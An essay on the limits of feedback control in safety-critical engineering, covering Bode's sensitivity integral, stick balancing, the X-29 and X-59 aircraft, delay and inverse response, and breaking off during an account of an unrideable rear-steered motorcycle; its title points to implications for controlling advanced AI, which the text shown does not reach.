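# Limits of feedback control in safety-critical engineering, and what they imply for advanced AI

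## What a feedback loop needs, and what counts as a limit on it

Feedback control steers a system by repeatedly measuring it and correcting it. Thermostats and cruise controls use it, and so do aircraft, insulin pumps, nuclear reactors and power grids, where a wrong correction can kill people. Control engineers have known since the first half of the twentieth century that feedback has limits, and they can write many of those limits as formulas. Some writers on AI have borrowed the formulas, or at least the vocabulary, to argue about whether people can keep control of advanced AI systems. Judging those arguments requires some understanding of how a feedback loop works.

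### Once round the loop

A person steps into a shower that is too cold. Their skin senses the temperature. They compare it with the temperature they want, decide on a correction, turn the tap and wait for the new mixture to arrive. Then they repeat the process. Engineers call the water and pipes the *plant*, meaning the system under control. The skin is the *sensor*, the hand and tap together are the *actuator*, and the person's judgement is the *controller*, which turns measurements into corrective commands. In other loops the controller is a circuit, a program or an organisation.

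Two unwanted signals enter the loop. A *disturbance* pushes the plant off course, as when someone elsewhere in the house opens a cold tap. *Measurement noise* corrupts the reading, as numb skin does. Åström (2020) explains in *Feedback Fundamentals* that feedback weakens disturbances, makes good systems from bad components and can stabilise an unstable plant, but it also carries measurement noise into the plant and may itself cause instability. For example, if an impatient bather turns the tap again before the last correction has arrived, the water swings between scalding and freezing even though nothing in the plumbing is broken.

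### Frequency response, poles and zeros

If you turn the tap back and forth once every few minutes, the water temperature follows almost in full, but if you do it several times a second, the changes average out before the water reaches your skin. A plant's *frequency response* gives, for each frequency of wobble at the input, the size of the output wobble relative to the input (the gain) and how far the output lags behind (the phase, in degrees, with 360 to a full cycle). For a stable plant, these two curves are enough to predict the response to any input if the plant is *linear*, so that twice the input gives twice the output, and *time-invariant*, so that it responds the same way tomorrow as today.

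A *pole* describes how the plant moves without control. In the simplest case it is a single number p, and a deviation changes over time in proportion to e^(pt). Cooling coffee has a negative p, so its difference from room temperature shrinks. A broomstick balanced on a palm has a positive p, called an *unstable pole*, so any tilt grows until something corrects it. If all the stick's mass is at the top, p is the square root of g/L, where g is the acceleration of gravity and L is the stick's length. For a one-metre stick, p is about 3 per second, so a small tilt nearly triples every third of a second.

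Hoagg and Bernstein (2007) describe a *zero* as blocking one particular input signal from reaching the output. Most blocked signals are harmless, but a zero in the right half-plane (one with a positive real part) blocks a signal that grows. If an actuator applies the signal e^t to a stable plant with a zero at 1, the input grows without bound while the sensor's reading of the output approaches 0.

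Poles are a property of the plant, so a designer has to redesign the plant to change one, as Åström points out. Zeros depend partly on where the instruments are, so adding or moving a sensor or actuator can shift or remove a zero.

### Sensitivity and margins

A signal that travels once around the loop, through controller and plant, comes back multiplied by a factor L, the loop gain, which varies with frequency. Two functions of L describe most of what feedback does. The *sensitivity function*, S = 1/(1 + L), is the factor by which feedback shrinks or amplifies a disturbance. The *complementary sensitivity*, T = L/(1 + L), measures how strongly the output follows both commands and measurement noise. When L = 9, S is 0.1 and T is 0.9, so the loop removes nine tenths of a disturbance but passes nine tenths of the sensor's error to the output.

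In such a loop, S + T = 1 at every frequency, whatever the controller. In *2 principles of feedback design*, Chen states the conflict in terms of the loop gain L, which has to be far above 1 to reject disturbances and far below 1 to ignore noise. Designers therefore keep the loop gain high for slow changes, where most disturbances lie, and low for fast ones, where sensor noise usually concentrates. If disturbance and noise occupy the same frequency, no tuning can separate them, and the remedy is a better sensor.

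L also has a phase. When a signal returns half a cycle late, its sign flips and the correction pushes the wrong way. With L = −0.5, S is 2, so feedback doubles the disturbance (T is then −1, so S + T is still one). As L approaches −1, S grows without limit and the loop oscillates on its own. Safety therefore depends on how far L stays from −1 across all frequencies. *Limitations for SISO systems* shows that the shortest distance is one divided by the *peak sensitivity*, the largest magnitude of S.

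Engineers usually express that distance as two *stability margins*. The gain margin is the factor by which the loop gain could rise before the loop becomes unstable. For the bather, it is how much hotter the boiler could run before the usual turn of the tap starts the swings. The phase margin is the extra lag the loop could absorb, such as the lag from a longer pipe. By the formulas in Åström's lecture, a peak sensitivity of 2 guarantees a gain margin of at least 2 and a phase margin of at least about 29 degrees, while a peak of 1.4 guarantees at least 3.5 and about 42 degrees.

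One good response curve is not enough to show that a feedback loop works. Åström gives the example of a plant with an unstable pole at 1 and a controller with a zero at the same place. The two cancel in the calculated response to a command, so the output follows the command smoothly. But a small constant disturbance to the plant makes the output grow as e^t, because the plant is still unstable and the controller no longer acts on the instability. Åström therefore insists on checking the responses to commands, disturbances and noise together, at both the actuator and the output.

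### Theorems, hardware ceilings and operating rules

Engineers use the word "limit" for a theorem that constrains every controller in a stated class, for a ceiling that particular hardware sets, and for a rule that people impose. The X-29, an American research aircraft of the 1980s with forward-swept wings, was subject to all three. Gunter Stein, whose employer Honeywell supplied the X-29's control system, described this in a 1989 lecture, *Respect the Unstable*, published as Stein (2003).

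The designers had made the aircraft unstable on purpose, for aerodynamic efficiency, and in some flight conditions its unstable pole reached 6 radians per second. The hardware set the ceilings. Stein goes through the loop piece by piece, giving for each the frequency up to which engineers could rely on its behaviour:

| Part of the loop | Approximate ceiling (radians per second) |
|---|---|
| Motion sensors | 120 |
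| Airflow over the control surfaces | 100 |
| Hydraulic actuators, for small movements | 70 |
| Fuselage, which begins to bend | 40 |
| Flight computer, sampling 80 times a second | 30–40 |

Stein calls the resulting overall ceiling the *available bandwidth*. Here it is about 40 radians per second, or about 6 cycles per second. It is a property of the equipment, so changing the control law cannot raise it.

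The rule, a military specification, required a phase margin of 45 degrees and a gain margin of 6 decibels, a factor of two. Several design teams failed to find a controller that met it, because Bode's integral, a theorem about the sensitivity function, rules out such a margin for that pole, that bandwidth and the performance wanted. The prototype loop that Stein derived from the theorem reached a phase margin of 35 degrees. The programme eventually obtained relief from the specification, and the aircraft flew with the smaller margin.

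A decision changed the rule, and a stiffer fuselage with a faster computer would have raised the ceiling but made the aircraft heavier and more expensive. Only the theorem could not be changed. Calling all three limits "fundamental" hides what, if anything, would change each one, which is the most useful thing to know about it.

Theorems about the limits of feedback hold only under their assumptions. The classical ones usually assume a linear, time-invariant plant and controller, often with one input and one output, and real plants seldom meet these conditions. In *The Milieu, Science & Logic of Feedback Control*, Bitmead (2025) writes that the textbook method of building a linear time-invariant model, applying the design tools and walking away usually fails at the first obstacle and at many later ones. The paper opens with Åström's saying that the cardinal sin in control is "to believe that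 the plant is given". The choice and placement of sensors and actuators change what any controller can achieve, so a proof that a goal is impossible with one arrangement may be a reason to build another.

Sometimes a limit disappears when engineers can use a wider class of controllers. Suppose a deviation doubles at every step, and the actuator either adds the commanded amount or subtracts it, but engineers don't know which. A linear time-invariant controller that stabilises one version fails on the other. A controller that tries one direction, checks whether the deviation shrank and switches if it did not will stabilise both. In *Robust Stabilization of Discrete-Time Linear Systems Requires Nonlinear Dynamic Feedback*, Shakouri, Heidema and van Waarde (2026) proved a more general result for any closed and bounded set of linear plants. If each plant could be stabilised by some controller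 when engineers know which plant they have, then one nonlinear controller with a memory can stabilise every plant in the set, even where no single linear controller can.

Their construction divides the set into finitely many groups, with a control gain for each. The controller applies one gain, stores a prediction of how far the deviation should shrink by the next step, and moves on to the next gain when the prediction fails. The result relies on the strong assumptions that the controller reads the plant's whole internal state without noise and that the actuator delivers whatever the controller commands.

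Other limits hold even when the controller need not be linear or time-invariant. In *Information-Theoretic Performance Limitations of Feedback Control*, Fang and Zhu (2019) sought limits of this kind so that they would apply to machine-learning controllers. They assume little more than causality, meaning that the controller acts only on signals that have already arrived, and derive a lower bound on the error that depends only on how unpredictable the disturbance is given its own past. If the disturbance is Gaussian (bell-curve), the root-mean-square error cannot fall below the standard deviation of the part of the next disturbance that the past leaves unpredictable.

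That class is very wide, so the bound is modest. It does not account for unstable poles, weak actuators or bad models, so a real loop may perform far worse than the bound. The theorem also does not cover controllers with a separate forecast of the disturbance, such as one from a weather radar.

### Controllable on paper

The state-space theory that Rudolf Kalman developed around 1960 describes a plant by a list of internal variables, called its state. A plant is *controllable* if some input can take it from any state to any other in finite time. It is *observable* if the record of its inputs and outputs over some period determines its state at the start of that period. For linear plants, an algebraic test determines whether each property holds. Neither property guarantees that control will work, although the names can suggest it.

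The definitions of controllability and observability allow unlimited effort, precision and speed. For example, suppose water flows through four identical tanks in a row, and the only input is the temperature of the water entering the first. This plant is controllable, so some sequence of inlet temperatures will leave the tanks, at a chosen moment, alternately one degree above and one degree below their starting temperature. If water spends 100 seconds in each tank and the manoeuvre has to finish in 400 seconds, the inlet must at one point run more than 100 degrees above its starting value. The one-degree differences then fade, because in a steady flow all four tanks end up at the same temperature. The plant is also observable from a thermometer in the last tank, but working out the first tank's original temperature requires magnifying tiny features of the reading, which magnifies the thermometer's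 errors too.

This problem is worse in larger systems. In *Controllability transition and nonlocality in network control*, Sun and Motter (2013) simulated random networks with linear dynamics. According to Kalman's test, a single input could control any of these networks. They computed the lowest-energy input for reaching a given target and counted a run as a success if the network ended within a millionth of a unit of that target. The runs always failed when only a few nodes had inputs, and abruptly began to succeed once roughly a fifth of the nodes had their own inputs.

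In networks of 100 nodes with 15 inputs, the computed path to a target one hundredth of a unit away averaged about 100,000 units in length. Rounding errors in the sixteenth digit were enough to make such a manoeuvre fail, and Sun and Motter showed that more digits would barely help, because the required precision grows exponentially as inputs are removed. The simulation had no noise or model error, so these failures came from computation alone. Physical valves and motors are far less accurate than sixteen digits, so real systems would, if anything, do worse.

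*The paradox of controlling complex networks* (2015) later redefined a network as controllable only if the control calculation can reach the required precision despite measurement error. By that standard, most networks in the regime that looked best on the structural test were uncontrollable. Hardware is also a limit in *Controllability Metrics, Limitations and Algorithms for Complex Networks* (2013), because a network may be controllable from any single node yet need more input than the actuator can deliver.

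Controllability and observability do not measure sensitivity or margins. An unstable plant can have both properties and still leave every possible controller with a margin too small for safe flight. For a time, many theorists seem to have overlooked sensitivity and margins. In his introduction to the printed version of Stein's lecture, Åström recalled the comments of young control scientists brought up on state-space theory: "I believed that controllability and observability were the only things that mattered."

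## The trade-off that binds every controller of an unstable system

Bode's sensitivity integral shows how close to instability a loop has to run, which controllability and observability do not. Hendrik Bode, who designed telephone amplifiers at Bell Laboratories, published it in 1945 as a constraint on the sensitivity function S. Take the natural logarithm of the size of S, so that shrinking a disturbance counts as negative and amplifying it as positive, and add it up over every frequency ω from zero to infinity. If the plant and the controller are both stable, the total is zero:

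∫ ln|S| dω = 0

In the 1980s the control theorists Jim Freudenberg and D. P. Looze extended the result to loops with unstable poles. The total is then positive, so feedback has to amplify more than it shrinks:

∫ ln|S| dω = π × (sum of the unstable poles)

For complex poles, only the real part counts. The sum includes any unstable poles in the controller as well as those in the plant.

Suppose a stable loop cuts disturbances to a tenth over a band 1 radian per second wide. The natural logarithm of a tenth is −2.3, so amplification at other frequencies must contribute +2.3. The loop could amplify disturbances tenfold over another band of the same width, or by 26 per cent over a band ten times as wide. The designer can choose where the amplification goes and how widely to spread it, but can't change the total.

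Stein compared the integral to the conservation laws for mass and energy. The conserved quantity had no name, so he proposed "dirt". He described a control designer as a ditch digger who leaves a mound for every hole, and automated design tools as bigger digging machines that remove no more dirt than a shovel does. He admitted that he had learned this late. He met the version for stable systems once as a student in the 1960s, in an optional reading, and first saw the version for unstable systems in a 1983 talk by Freudenberg. Someone at the talk remarked that it was only a version of Jensen's theorem, which mathematicians had known for a long time.

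### Why the total cannot change

*Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints* (Emami-Naeini and de Roover, 2019) proves the result with little more than the roots of polynomials, whereas textbook proofs use complex analysis. If the loop gain is written as a ratio of two polynomials, L = N/D, then S = 1/(1 + L) = D/(D + N). The roots of D are the open-loop poles, which describe how the plant and controller behave before they are connected in a loop, and the roots of D + N are the closed-loop poles, which describe how they behave afterwards.

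The logarithm turns this ratio into a sum with one term for each pole, and a standard integral gives the area under that sum. A pole's speed here means the rate at which its motion grows or decays. The total area is the sum of the open-loop poles' speeds minus the sum of the closed-loop poles' speeds, all multiplied by π/2.

If D has a degree at least two higher than N, adding N to D leaves the first two coefficients of D unchanged. The second coefficient determines the sum of the roots, so feedback can move the poles but cannot change their sum. When every pole is stable before and after, their total speed is also unchanged, and the area is zero. An unstable pole at +p adds p to the sum, whereas a stable pole of the same speed would subtract p. The total open-loop speed therefore exceeds the total closed-loop speed by 2p, and the area is πp.

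For example, a plant might have poles at +1 and −3, with a controller that multiplies the error by a constant. One choice of constant puts both closed-loop poles at −1, so the poles still add up to −2. The speeds added up to 1 + 3 = 4 and now add up to 1 + 1 = 2, so the area is π/2 × (4 − 2) = π, as the formula requires. This loop is stable, but it amplifies disturbances at every frequency, and the slowest ones threefold. If the engineer raises the gain about eightfold, the area is still π, but feedback now cuts slow disturbances to a tenth and more than triples those near 5.6 radians per second.

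The result depends on the condition on the degrees. Emami-Naeini and de Roover give the example L = (s + 1)/s², which has only one more pole than zeros, and there the area is −π/2, so feedback shrinks more than it amplifies. This exception rarely applies to physical equipment, because every sensor, actuator and computer adds lag at high frequencies, so a real loop gain eventually falls faster than the exception allows. The integral also assumes that the controller stabilises the loop, and that the loop is linear and time-invariant with one input and one output.

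### How finite bandwidth gives the integral force

Theorists have sometimes argued that the integral hardly restricts designers, because frequency has no upper limit and the amplification could be spread until it is too small to matter. Spread over a band 1,000 radians per second wide, the 2.3 units in the earlier example would amplify disturbances by about a quarter of one per cent.

Stein answered that keeping S even slightly above 1 requires careful control of the loop gain L. Since S = 1/(1 + L), L has to be a small number that points towards −1, and it has to keep the right size and phase across the whole band. A loop gain that merely fades out does not do this. At high frequencies, the structure flexes in ways that change with fuel and load, and the computer's samples are too far apart, so engineers may know that L is small without knowing its phase.

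Available bandwidth matters because, beyond it, the designer can guarantee only that the loop gain falls quickly. If the gain has fallen to 5 per cent at 40 radians per second and then drops with the square of frequency, all higher frequencies together contribute at most about 2 units of area, and nobody can say in advance whether those units will help or hurt. An unstable pole at 6 radians per second requires nearly 19 units, so almost all of that area has to lie below 40 radians per second.

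A lower bound on the peak follows at once. Write Wa for the available bandwidth and neglect the small tail beyond it. The average of ln|S| between zero and Wa is then πp/Wa, and a maximum is never smaller than an average, so

peak S ≥ exp(πp/Wa)

for every linear controller, however clever the method behind it. Only the ratio of the pole to the bandwidth appears. A fast instability is manageable with fast equipment, and a slow one can defeat slow equipment.

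### Balancing a stick

A shorter stick has a faster unstable pole, because the pole p equals √(g/length). Stein put the bandwidth of a person balancing a stick at about 2 cycles per second, or roughly 10 to 15 radians per second, which allows for the time needed to see, decide and move an arm. At exactly 2 cycles per second, the bound is exp(p/4).

| Stick length | Unstable pole (per second) | Lowest possible peak S | Distance from L to −1 at that peak |
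|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 2.2 | 1.7 | 0.57 |
| 1 m | 3.1 | 2.2 | 0.46 |
| 50 cm | 4.4 | 3.0 | 0.33 |
| 25 cm | 6.3 | 4.8 | 0.21 |
| 10 cm | 9.9 | 12 | 0.08 |

Cutting the stick to a quarter of its length doubles the pole and squares the peak. With a 10-centimetre stick, an error of less than a tenth in the strength or timing of the hand's response can make the loop unstable, and people are not that precise. Stein saw the steep part of the curve begin at about 45 centimetres (a foot and a half).

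Leong and Doyle (2016) refined the model in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*. A uniform stick behaves like a stick two thirds as long with all its weight at the top, so an ordinary metre-long stick belongs between the second and third rows of the table. Weight hardly matters, and they calculated that a 20-kilogram gym bar is no harder to balance than a light stick, although it is tiring to hold up.

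The complementary sensitivity T measures how strongly errors in what the person sees affect the stick's motion. If the person reacts after a delay τ, the peak of T is at least exp(pτ). For a typical delay of 0.3 seconds and a one-metre stick with its weight at the top, this minimum is about 2.6. In the model, the peak falls between 1 and 2 cycles per second, the same range in which sticks wobble in experiments.

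Where the person looks matters even more than the stick's length. Halving the length raises the bound from 2.6 to about 4. Watching only the midpoint of the full-length stick, with a cap to block the view of the top, raises it to about 15. Looking low gives the plant a zero in the right half-plane, because at some rates of swing the midpoint looks still while the stick is moving. Anyone with an extendable pointer can check this.

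If only the ratio of pole to bandwidth matters, and reaction delay sets the bandwidth, then doubling the delay should halve the fastest pole a person can handle. Since the pole varies with the inverse square root of length, the shortest manageable stick should become four times as long. *Virtual stick balancing* (Kovacs, Milton and Insperger, 2019) tested this square law on 27 people, who used a mouse to balance a simulated stick. The volunteers' reaction delays averaged 0.23 to 0.27 seconds, depending on the test. The computer added 0.12 seconds, and the experimenters added up to 0.3 more in small steps. At each step, they searched for the shortest stick that the person could keep within 20 degrees of upright for 20 seconds in at least one of five tries.

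The square law fitted most people well, accounting for more than 85 per cent of the variation in 21 of the 27. But everyone needed a longer stick than the theoretical minimum for their delay. For a controller that reacts to the stick's angle and speed, that minimum is three quarters of g times the delay squared, or about 1.1 metres for a total delay of 0.39 seconds. This assumes perfectly judged force, and a 10 per cent error in the response to the angle more than doubles the minimum length. The volunteers were beginners with an hour's practice, so experts would presumably come closer to the minimum.

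### The X-29 on the back of an envelope

Controlling the X-29's pitch is mathematically close to balancing a stick. Its designers wanted the aircraft to be only mildly unstable, and only at supersonic speeds. But the point where lift acts on a wing moves forward as an aircraft slows below the speed of sound, which made the X-29 severely unstable at subsonic speeds. For a pilot without automatic help, controlling its pitch would have been like balancing a stick one foot long.

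Stein wanted an estimate that also allowed for performance, since a flight control system has to do more than keep the aircraft from diverging. He drew an idealised sensitivity curve. Below W1, the frequency up to which the pilot needs good control, S rises in proportion to frequency until it reaches its peak, M. From W1 to the available bandwidth, Wa, it stays at M, because a flat top gives the lowest peak for a given area under log S. Beyond Wa it equals 1.

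The area under the logarithm of the first piece is W1(ln M − 1). The second piece contributes (Wa − W1) ln M, and the third nothing. Bode's integral requires the total to equal πp, so

Wa ln M − W1 = πp

and therefore

M = exp((πp + W1)/Wa)

For the X-29, p was 6, W1 was 3 and Stein took Wa to be 40, all in radians per second. The exponent is therefore (6π + 3)/40 = 0.546, which makes M about 1.73, compared with the 1.75 Stein gave.

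A peak of 1.73 guarantees a gain margin of about 7.5 decibels, which satisfies the military requirement of 6, but a phase margin of only 34 degrees, short of the required 45. Guaranteeing 45 degrees requires a peak below about 1.31. With the same pole and the same performance, that would take an available bandwidth of about 82 radians per second, twice what Stein thought the aircraft had. Lowering the performance target would barely help, because even with W1 at zero, the guaranteed phase margin rises only to about 36 degrees.

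Strictly, the integral limits the peak of S, which guarantees only a minimum phase margin. A designer can increase the phase margin at the frequency where engineers measure it while letting the loop pass closer to −1 at another. This meets the specification without making the aircraft more tolerant of error overall. Measurements from the X-29's flight tests closely matched the 35-degree loop that Stein had derived from the integral.

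The design teams did not do this calculation at the start. They used automated design tools, and each team blamed the others' failure to reach 45 degrees on poor work. In the spoken version of his lecture, Stein recalled that "we argued for years" about what one team or another was doing wrong. Under the relaxed specification, the aircraft completed 374 test flights without a control accident.

Stein used the same curves to derive a rule of thumb that the available bandwidth should be at least ten times the unstable pole. With W1 small, a ratio of ten gives a peak of about 1.37 and a guaranteed phase margin of about 43 degrees, close to the usual requirement. The X-29's ratio was 6.7. A person balancing a stick would need one about six metres long to reach a ratio of ten.

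This analysis applies only to small movements. When an actuator reaches its maximum speed, as happened in the 1989 crash of a Saab Gripen prototype, the loop stops being linear and the integral no longer applies.

### Where the 40 radians per second came from

Everything in the X-29 calculation is exact or well measured except the available bandwidth, which Stein estimated from a list of hardware. NASA later had a practical reason to check this estimate, because engineers on the X-59 were also struggling to meet the standard margins. NASA and Lockheed Martin were developing the X-59 as a research aircraft, with a shape designed to turn the sonic boom into a quiet thump. Grauer's *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral* first repeated the earlier analysis with six detailed models of the X-29. They covered three flight conditions, each with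 the main digital control system and with the analogue backup, and included the actuators, sensors, filters and delays.

Stein's figure of 40 was about right, but his reasons for it were wrong. He had attributed it to fuselage bending and the computer's sampling rate. According to NASA's records, the first structural vibrations were at about 70 radians per second. The computer did run at 80 cycles per second, but it alternated between pitch and the other axes, so each axis got 40 updates a second. That was still fast enough for the motion the computer had to control.

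The main restriction was the slow response of the hydraulic actuators, which had a pole at about 20 radians per second. In one of the backup-mode models, the actuators and the basic controller gave an effective bandwidth of about 25 radians per second. Adding the sensor and the filters that suppress structural vibration cut it to about 16. The control law offset some of the lag with *lead compensation*, a filter that responds partly to how fast a signal is changing. Including this filter raised the bandwidth to about 40.

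Stein had treated available bandwidth as something the hardware fixes before anyone designs a controller. On the X-29 it depended on both the hardware and the controller, and Grauer suggests calling it an *effective* available bandwidth. At each of the three stages, Grauer integrated ln|S| numerically and got 9.5872, which matches π times that model's unstable pole to every decimal place shown. Lead compensation gave the designers a wider range of frequencies over which to spread ln|S|, but it didn't change the total.

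This weakens the back-of-the-envelope argument, because bandwidth appears in an exponent. An engineer doing the calculation before the control law existed would probably have used the actuator's bandwidth of 20 radians per second, which gives a peak of 3.0 and a guaranteed phase margin of 19 degrees. A bandwidth of 25 gives a peak of 2.4, and 40 gives 1.7. Any of these results would have shown the teams that the standard margins were in doubt, but the peak of 3.0 might have persuaded someone to cancel an aircraft that went on to fly safely.

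The detailed models also show that the X-29 was less robust than Stein's curves implied, as measured by its overall distance from instability. At Mach 0.9 and 8,000 feet, with the digital system, the pole was 5.1 and the phase margin was 35 degrees, as Stein had reported. But the peak of S was 2.7, where his formula would give about 1.6, so at some other frequency the loop came much closer to −1 than the phase margin suggested. At Mach 0.7, the digital system had a phase margin of exactly 45 degrees and a peak of 1.8.

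### The same sum on the X-59

The X-59's worst unstable pole is about 3.1 radians per second, half that of the X-29, which alone would make it easier to control. But its structure starts to vibrate at about 33 radians per second, also roughly half the X-29's figure, so the ratio between the two hardly improves. The low-frequency vibration also prevented the engineers from simply adding lead compensation as they had in the X-29's backup system.

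The X-59 uses the same type of actuator as the X-29. From that alone, an engineer might guess an available bandwidth of 25 radians per second and a W1 between 1 and 10. At the worst pole, the formula gives a peak between 1.5 and 2.2. Grauer compared this kind of estimate with 203 models across the range of speeds and altitudes, all in the configuration that includes the most unstable cases. The estimate was too optimistic and did not follow the trend in the models.

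Fitting the formula to the models afterwards produced the opposite problem, making the stability margins look smaller than they were. The average curve implies a peak of about 2.65 at the worst pole, which guarantees a phase margin of at least 22 degrees and a gain margin of at least 4 decibels. The margins that Grauer computed directly from the models were about 40 degrees and 5 to 6 decibels over much of the flight range, and Grauer judged them adequate.

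"Adequate" here means adequate by a relaxed standard. As on the X-29, the engineers had replaced the general military requirements with lower ones, reasoning that the general figures have to cover a fleet's whole service life, while the X-59 has a single research mission. That seems reasonable to me as engineering practice, but it means the direct calculation did not prove the original concern mistaken.

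The X-59 first flew in October 2025 (NASA, 2026) and first flew faster than sound on 5 June 2026 (Hatfield, 2026, *NASA's X-59 Aircraft Flies Supersonic for First Time*). *NASA's Quiet Supersonic Plane Builds Momentum Through 25th Flight* (dpa-AFX) reported that after 25 flights the aircraft's behaviour closely matched the simulations, with no unexpected instability or excessive vibration. This supports the models engineers use to compute margins. It is weaker evidence about the margins, because an aircraft whose control loop has a thin margin can also fly smoothly until something in the aircraft changes.

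Grauer concludes that Stein's method gives useful insight but is too imprecise for setting a design's actual limits, and prefers detailed models, direct calculation of margins and large numbers of simulated flights. Those methods need a design to analyze, whereas the envelope calculation needs only three numbers. Its result is most trustworthy when the estimated peak is too high. If the peak is too high even at the highest bandwidth anyone can defend, including whatever lead compensation might add, another round of controller design is unlikely to help, and the team has to change the airframe, the actuators or the requirement. The X-29 teams were in that position for years without knowing it. An acceptable estimate is much less conclusive, because the real loops on both aircraft had higher peaks than the simple estimates predicted.

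## Delay and inverse response: when correction comes late or starts the wrong way

Available bandwidth combines the effects of everything that slows a loop down. Two of the causes have exact bounds of their own: delay, where the full correction arrives late, and *inverse response*, where the plant first moves in the wrong direction. Neither bound needs an estimate of bandwidth, which was the weak point of the X-29 calculation.

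### What a delay costs

A pure delay makes a signal arrive later without changing its size. If a signal oscillates f times a second and arrives d seconds late, the delay adds 360 × f × d degrees of phase lag. A delay of 0.2 seconds therefore adds about 7 degrees at one oscillation every ten seconds, 72 degrees at one per second and 180 degrees at two and a half per second. The loop gain has to fall below 1 well before the total lag reaches 180 degrees, or half a cycle.

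*Lecture 7 FRTN10 Multivariable Control* (Automatic Control LTH, Lund University, 2019) gives the rule of thumb that the frequency at which the loop gain passes through 1 should stay below about 1.6/d radians per second, where d is the delay in seconds. At that limit, the delay alone adds about 90 degrees of phase lag. *Limitations for SISO systems* gives a stricter limit of 1/d. For a delay of 0.2 seconds, the two limits are 8 and 5 radians per second.

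If the plant is stable, the designer can stay within this limit by turning the gain down and accepting a slow loop. That doesn't work for an unstable plant, because the loop has to act faster than the deviation grows. The Lund lecture's rule for this case is that the same frequency must be higher than the unstable pole p. A design can meet both rules only if p × d is less than about 1.6.

The exact result is the one that appeared earlier for stick balancing: with an unstable pole p and a delay d, the peak of the complementary sensitivity T is at least e^(pd). The proof evaluates the loop for signals that grow, as well as for steady wobbles:

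1. For a signal that grows at exactly the rate p, an unstable plant has infinite gain. The loop gain L is then infinite too, so T = L/(1 + L) equals 1, whatever the controller.
2. A copy of e^(pt) that arrives d seconds late is smaller by a factor of e^(pd). Everything else in T has to make up for this, so the rest of T equals e^(pd) at that growth rate.
3. For a steady wobble, the delay changes only the timing. T without its delay therefore has the same size as T at every frequency.
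4. By a theorem of complex analysis, the maximum modulus principle, a stable function is never larger for a growing signal than its peak over steady wobbles. So the peak of T is at least e^(pd).

The lower bound on the peak of T, e^(pd), is the factor by which a deviation grows in the d seconds before any response to it can arrive. If the deviation doubles once during the delay, the peak is at least 2, and if it doubles three times, the peak is at least 8.

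The peak of T also determines how wrong the designer's model may be. If the real plant may differ from the model by up to some percentage at every frequency, in size or timing, the loop is certain to remain stable only when that percentage is below 100 divided by the peak of T.

| p × d | Doublings during the delay | Lowest possible peak of T | Largest model error the loop can absorb |
|---|---|---|---|
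| 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 82% |
| 0.7 | 1 | 2.0 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.4 | 2.7 | 37% |
| 2 | 2.9 | 7.4 | 14% |
| 3 | 4.3 | 20 | 5% |

The bound is always finite, so a linear controller with a perfect model could in theory stabilise a plant at any p × d. People and simple controllers fail at much lower values. Åström, Klein and Lennartsson (2005), in *Bicycle Dynamics and Control*, state that nobody can stabilise a system by hand when p × d is above 2, and that comfortable control requires p × d below 0.2. They put a cyclist's steering delay at roughly 0.2 seconds, so a comfortable bicycle needs an unstable pole below about 1 per second.

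A stationary bicycle with a rider has an unstable pole of about 3 per second. An ordinary bicycle can still be ridden because, once it is rolling, its front fork turns into a lean by itself. In one model, this keeps the bicycle upright without help from the rider at speeds between about 6 and 10 metres per second.

Children learning to ride a bicycle tend to go too slowly to benefit. Klein, an engineer at the University of Illinois, and colleagues therefore changed the bicycle itself, replacing its wheels with rollers that are curved from side to side, like the rocker of a rocking chair. With the centre of mass at height h and a curve of radius R, the pole drops from √(g/h) to √((1 − R/h) × g/h). At a height of 1 metre, a radius of 90 centimetres lowers it from 3.1 to 1.0 per second. Instructors fitted more sharply curved rollers as a child improved. By 2005, about 600 children and young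 people, many of them with disabilities, had been through the programme.

### Starting the wrong way

A motorcyclist on a straight road sees a car appear from the right and pushes the handlebars to steer left. The motorcycle moves left for a moment, but this takes the wheels out from under the rider, so it leans right. The front fork turns into the lean, and the motorcycle curves right, into the car. Åström and colleagues attribute a significant number of accidents among novice riders to this. The remedy, counter-steering, is to briefly push the handlebars the other way first, so that the motorcycle leans in the direction of the intended turn. To demonstrate the effect, they suggest firing a model rocket fixed to the handlebars of a riderless bicycle, which ends up turning against the rocket's push.

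Mathematically, inverse response corresponds to a zero z in the right half-plane. The larger z is, the sooner the wrong-way movement ends. If the plant is stable, the controller can wait for it to end. *Limitations for SISO systems* shows that keeping the peak of S below 2 limits the bandwidth over which feedback can reduce disturbances to about z/2.

A loop like this can be slower than T suggests. In one example with a zero at 0.1 radians per second, the output takes around 30 seconds to respond, and S shows a reduction in disturbances only below about 0.04 radians per second. Yet T stays close to 1 up to about 1 radian per second, which suggests a loop that settles in a second or so.

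Delay and inverse response are closely related. Johansson's *EL2520 Control Theory and Practice* treats a delay d as approximately a zero at 2/d, so a delay of 0.2 seconds behaves much like a zero at 10 radians per second.

An unstable pole and a right-half-plane zero together make conflicting demands, because the loop has to be faster than the pole and slower than the zero. The resulting bound is

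peak S ≥ |(z + p)/(z − p)|

and the same bound applies to the peak of T. The proof resembles the one for delay. For a signal that grows at the rate z, the plant's output is zero, so L is 0 and S is 1. For a signal that grows at the rate p, L is infinite and S is 0. S must therefore contain the factor (s − p)/(s + p), where s is the growth rate. That factor has size 1 for every steady wobble, but at s = z it is only (z − p)/(z + p). The rest of S has to make up the difference, and the maximum modulus principle carries the result over to the peak.

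A zero at 4 and a pole at 1 give a minimum peak of 5/3, which is acceptable. Moving the pole to 3 raises the minimum peak to 7. If the zero and pole coincide, no controller can stabilise the plant.

Havre and Skogestad showed in *Performance limitations for unstable SISO plants* that bounds of this kind cannot be tightened when the plant has only one unstable pole or only one such zero, because some linear controller reaches them. That controller may need gain at arbitrarily high frequencies, so real equipment will do somewhat worse. For digital loops that act in steps, *How Are Learned Perception-Based Controllers Impacted by the Limits of Robust Control?* (2021) gives the equivalent bound on T, |(pq − 1)/(p − q)|, with the pole p and the zero q expressed as growth per step. Both versions cover only linear controllers, so strictly they do not apply to a neural network that acts as a nonlinear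 controller.

### The motorcycle that nobody could ride

In the late 1970s the US government's highway safety agency paid for the design of a safer motorcycle. The design called for a low centre of mass, a long wheelbase and separate wheels for steering and braking, all of which made sense for a stationary motorcycle. Since the front wheel does most of the braking, the rear wheel would have to steer.

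The contractor, South Coast Technology of Santa Barbara, took an existing mathematical model of a motorcycle, reversed the sign of its speed and tried a range of geometries. The unstable poles typically lay between 4 and 12 per second at speeds from 3 to 50 metres per second, and the engineers concluded that the instability was too fast for a human rider. They told the agency that a prototype would be pointless. The agency, which had done its own study, disagreed and insisted on a prototype.

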